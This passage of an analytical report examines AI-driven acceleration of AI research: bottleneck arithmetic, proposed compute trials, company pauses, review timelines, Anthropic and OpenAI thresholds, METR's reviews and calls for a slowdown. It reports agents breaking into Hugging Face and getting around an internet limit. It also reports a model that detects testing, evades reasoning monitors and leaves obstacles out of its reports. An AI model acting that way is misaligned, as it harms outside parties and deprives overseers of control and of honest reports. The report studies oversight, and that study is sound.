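| Fourth | 5.1 months | 6.4 | 2.07-fold | 64% |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 7.8 | 1.9-fold | 78% |
| Sixth | 2.8 months | 8.8 | 1.6-fold | 88% |

Overall progress accelerates for more than two years and then slows, even though AI improves its own part faster and faster throughout. The total gain can never exceed tenfold. During the first two years, the growth rate alone would look like self-sustaining acceleration with no bottleneck.

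A company could see the slowdown coming by tracking its costs. The part that never improves grows from 10% of the cost to 31% while overall progress is still speeding up. The company could then direct its AI at that part, but the acceleration lasts only if AI can improve it, and then whatever becomes scarce next.

### Experiments on the compute question

Ho and Whitfill think that theory and historical statistics have little more to offer for now, and they propose experiments. In one, a laboratory would randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and compare how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour. Doing this with human staff would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead.

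A laboratory would have to give its teams very different amounts of labour or chips. In the table for σ, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by 1.47 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5, a difference that a trial with a few dozen teams could easily miss. Ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 4.6 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.8 if it is 0.5. The laboratory could also take chips away, which costs less than buying more. With a tenth of its usual chips, a team would keep 46% of its research effort if σ is 2.58, but only 18% if it is 0.5. These figures assume that chips and labour have equal weight, but the laboratory could estimate the weights as well by varying both inputs.

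Two other kinds of experiment would test the limits of scale and data. Researchers could measure how often the gains from algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to larger ones. They could also train the same model on older and newer data, and then older and newer models on the same data, as Patel and Han did.

Only a few companies can afford to test algorithms at the scale of the best models, and a short compute trial may mostly favor quick improvements over ideas that take a year to develop. One reader who commented on Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that such trials were the right approach. The reader preferred to study what keeps AI from automating research tasks, such as its need for many examples and its difficulty learning on the job. Progress on those problems could also change the trials' results, because AI with better judgement might need fewer experiments.

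## Whether people could still slow the process

The claim that AI progress is moving "beyond human control" can mean three different things:

- People can't stop it. If they tried to halt the training of new models, it would go on anyway.
- People won't stop it. They could, but each company expects its rivals to carry on.
- People can't keep up with it. They still decide to build each model, but the next one arrives before they have finished checking the last.

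One of these can be true without the others. For example, a company can be fully able to stop a training run and still not have time to find out whether it should.

### Stopping a training run

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI development in 2026, which shows that companies can still stop. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. For Astra, its next flagship model, OpenAI also paused any work that didn't meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*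 (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around a limit on internet access. This time it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The full pause lasted less than eight weeks, because OpenAI had to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it on 17 November.

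In each case the work stopped when people decided to stop it. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre, and the company's staff start it, pay for it and can end it. They also still do essential parts of the research. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control of the process at Anthropic. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

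The pauses are weaker evidence about agents already at work, because a company can stop those only after it notices what they are doing. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 November, explains that the company depends on containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment, that is, on a model's own behaviour being safe.

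A pause also applies only to the company that pauses. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could keep using the model for research after its maker had stopped. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research.

### A three-month review

Even a company that can stop needs time to work out when it should. Suppose a company needs three months to review a new model, and the second model arrives six months after the first. AI speeds up development, so each interval between models is three-quarters as long as the one before.

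| Model | Months until the next model | Time left after the review | Newer models by the end of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3 months | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 months | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 11 days | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | None | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | None | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | None | 2 |

The reviewers remain equally thorough throughout, but from Model 4 on, they finish reviewing each model after it has helped build its successor. If they find that Model 6 leaves hidden weaknesses in the code it writes, the company also has to re-examine Models 7 and 8.

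The company could refuse to use a model in research until its review is over. If it did no work on the next model in the meantime, it would take about 38 months to get from Model 1 to Model 7, while a rival that never waited would take 20. In practice the company could keep working with an older, approved model, so it would lose less than 18 months. A strict waiting rule would also limit the loop to four generations a year at any company.

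Faster reviews would help too. If AI shortened each review by a quarter as well, checking would always take half the interval. But some checks are hard to shorten, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of real use, and people would have to trust the AI that did the reviewing.

The models may also be getting harder to check. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he doesn't expect this to last.

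Reviews at Anthropic already take about as long as the gaps between its models. Its three newest internal models finished training a month or two apart, though they may not all count as new generations. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished at least one of the models in that time. Similarly, METR's review of a February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 came out in May, after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier.

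A safety review that delays only public release does not slow the feedback loop, because a model can speed up research as soon as the company's own staff start using it. OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

### The thresholds companies have set

Companies have tried to decide in advance how much acceleration should make them take more care. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

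1. It observes or expects that overall capabilities are progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in August that it did not believe it had reached this threshold. In early November, it wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it.

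Her case is strong on the cause, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. Her case is less certain on the pace. METR's figure of 1.9 is just under two, and its conclusion covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest earlier one, and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow.

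The word "expects" in Anthropic's threshold supports Cotra's view, though, because it means Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a confirmed doubling. METR also saw a significant risk that progress would speed up further. A company that wanted to use its threshold as an early warning would probably act now rather than settle the baseline first.

Without that word, the threshold would work slowly. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year on its own index. It would take about five months to get 5.8 points ahead of the earlier trend, and a single model, Mythos Preview, once exceeded the trend by that much. Until then, it would be hard to tell a lasting doubling from one unusually good model.

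According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's plans would not require it to stop on reaching the threshold. By then, the company intends to have taken specific steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. These measures would make fast progress safer but would not necessarily slow it.

#### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI said that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches that level, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The card calls Astra the first model at the High level that OpenAI is "deploying externally", so the company may have had others that it used only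 internally.

The High rating describes a smaller effect than its name suggests. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model counted as High if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. If that doubled the work of the research staff, then under the earlier illustration of uplift, research effort would rise to 1.26 times its old level and overall progress would be about 11% faster. The next level, "Critical", required either AI that could do all the research by itself or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

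OpenAI may have changed these definitions since. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. If OpenAI kept the old wording, a doubling of the pace, Anthropic's threshold, would be well below OpenAI's speed threshold for Critical.

#### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Thresholds are only useful if companies judge honestly and competently whether they have reached them. METR has checked Anthropic's judgement twice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate. Besides the problems with the staff survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed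 up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, before AI could do all of that research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make and keeps the same verdict on the evidence.

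According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still called the risk from automated research "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction, because its models had little room left to improve on its best tests and it therefore had less evidence to rely on. METR's second review, published in November, found that the public version of Anthropic's report understated how much progress was accelerating.

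In February Anthropic reached a conclusion that METR later accepted, but didn't support it properly. In its August report, its estimate of the pace was itself too low, and that pace decides whether it has reached its threshold. An outside reviewer that Anthropic had chosen to let in corrected the estimate, but only about three months later. The trust that helps oversee the company had the power to ask for an outside review, but Mowshowitz noted that it hadn't used that power when the August report came out.

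### Pausing while rivals carry on

The pauses also give some evidence about whether competition would keep a company from stopping. They were all short, which may only mean that the repairs didn't take long. OpenAI restarted its large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, as a careful company should.

But short pauses also sacrifice little progress. At the public index's pace of 14 points a year, a two-week pause gives up about half a point, and an eight-week pause about two points. OpenAI also made a more lasting sacrifice, since Constantin reports that its new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, but that is only about two months' growth in the world's AI computing capacity. These decisions show that companies will make small sacrifices for safety, but not what a company would do if the repair took a year and its rivals kept training.

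OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice with GPT-6.1 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September the company dropped the model's planned October release over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. This is the best example from 2026 of a company giving up a finished product, and presumably a lot of revenue, because of how the product behaved.

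OpenAI released a replacement within fifty days of the news. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. By its own figures, OpenAI had not fallen behind. The company also did not claim a large gain in safety. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

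Anthropic has said that competition affects when it would pause development. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the public version of the race model, in which the leader takes precautions only when its rivals are far behind.

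A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the dangerous system first. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and then none of them stops. Pauses were still possible under the new policy, and Anthropic interrupted some of its training that summer. Because it had no significant lead at the time, the policy didn't require those interruptions.

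#### The call for a joint slowdown

Companies would lose much less by stopping under an agreement, because their rivals would stop too. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

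The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry didn't need a slowdown, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

Three of the leading developers therefore agreed with Anthropic in principle, but they were still some way from a binding agreement. Huang's company sells chips that developers would need less urgently in a slowdown, and Trump leads the government best placed to enforce one on American companies. On 29 September six large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers how companies supervise their work and does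 not address how fast they develop AI.

Anthropic had not visibly slowed down by the end of October, when METR finished its assessment. That was less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, too soon to expect much change in a measure that covers a whole year. The call for a slowdown therefore so far shows only what the companies say they would accept.

#### The September warning

On 28 September a group of researchers and policy experts published a warning in which they asked more of governments than Amodei did in his essay. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Olson (2026) summarises their paper in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. The group argues that once AI can do research as well as human experts, one developer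 could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes only weeks.

They ask for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause or slow automated research if necessary. They also say the explosion is far from certain, because shortages of computing power, difficulties in automating the work, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

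Pachocki and Clark hold senior positions at companies that could slow down now, so their signatures raise the same doubts as any company's call for joint restraint. Those doubts apply less to Hinton, because he left Google and has warned about AI's dangers for years. The agreement among the three shows that some people who know the research firsthand also fear losing control, though it doesn't make the scenario likely.

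The paper's most quoted sentence is that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". This could happen even if people could still switch everything off, because problems take time to discover. Suppose a year's worth of progress took four weeks. OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find out that its agents were probably responsible, and a week's delay would allow three months of progress. Anthropic's August misjudgement lasted about twelve weeks before METR published its correction, which would be long enough for three years of progress.

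A company that paused alone would also fall further behind if the loop ran faster. Today, a two-week pause puts a company two weeks behind a rival that carries on at the same pace. In the four-week scenario, it would put the company behind by six months of progress at today's rate. Companies would therefore have more to lose by stopping alone just when a pause would do the most good. This favours agreeing on the rules for a pause early, while companies have less to lose from one.

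By late November the companies had made some changes, mostly to their own procedures. OpenAI says it now wants stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, and that its new requirements slow its releases. McCandlish had said that Anthropic's promised report on its own progress would also set out new steps on safety and security. On 17 November OpenAI released the first model it rates High for AI self-improvement, so outside customers can now use such a system in their own AI research.
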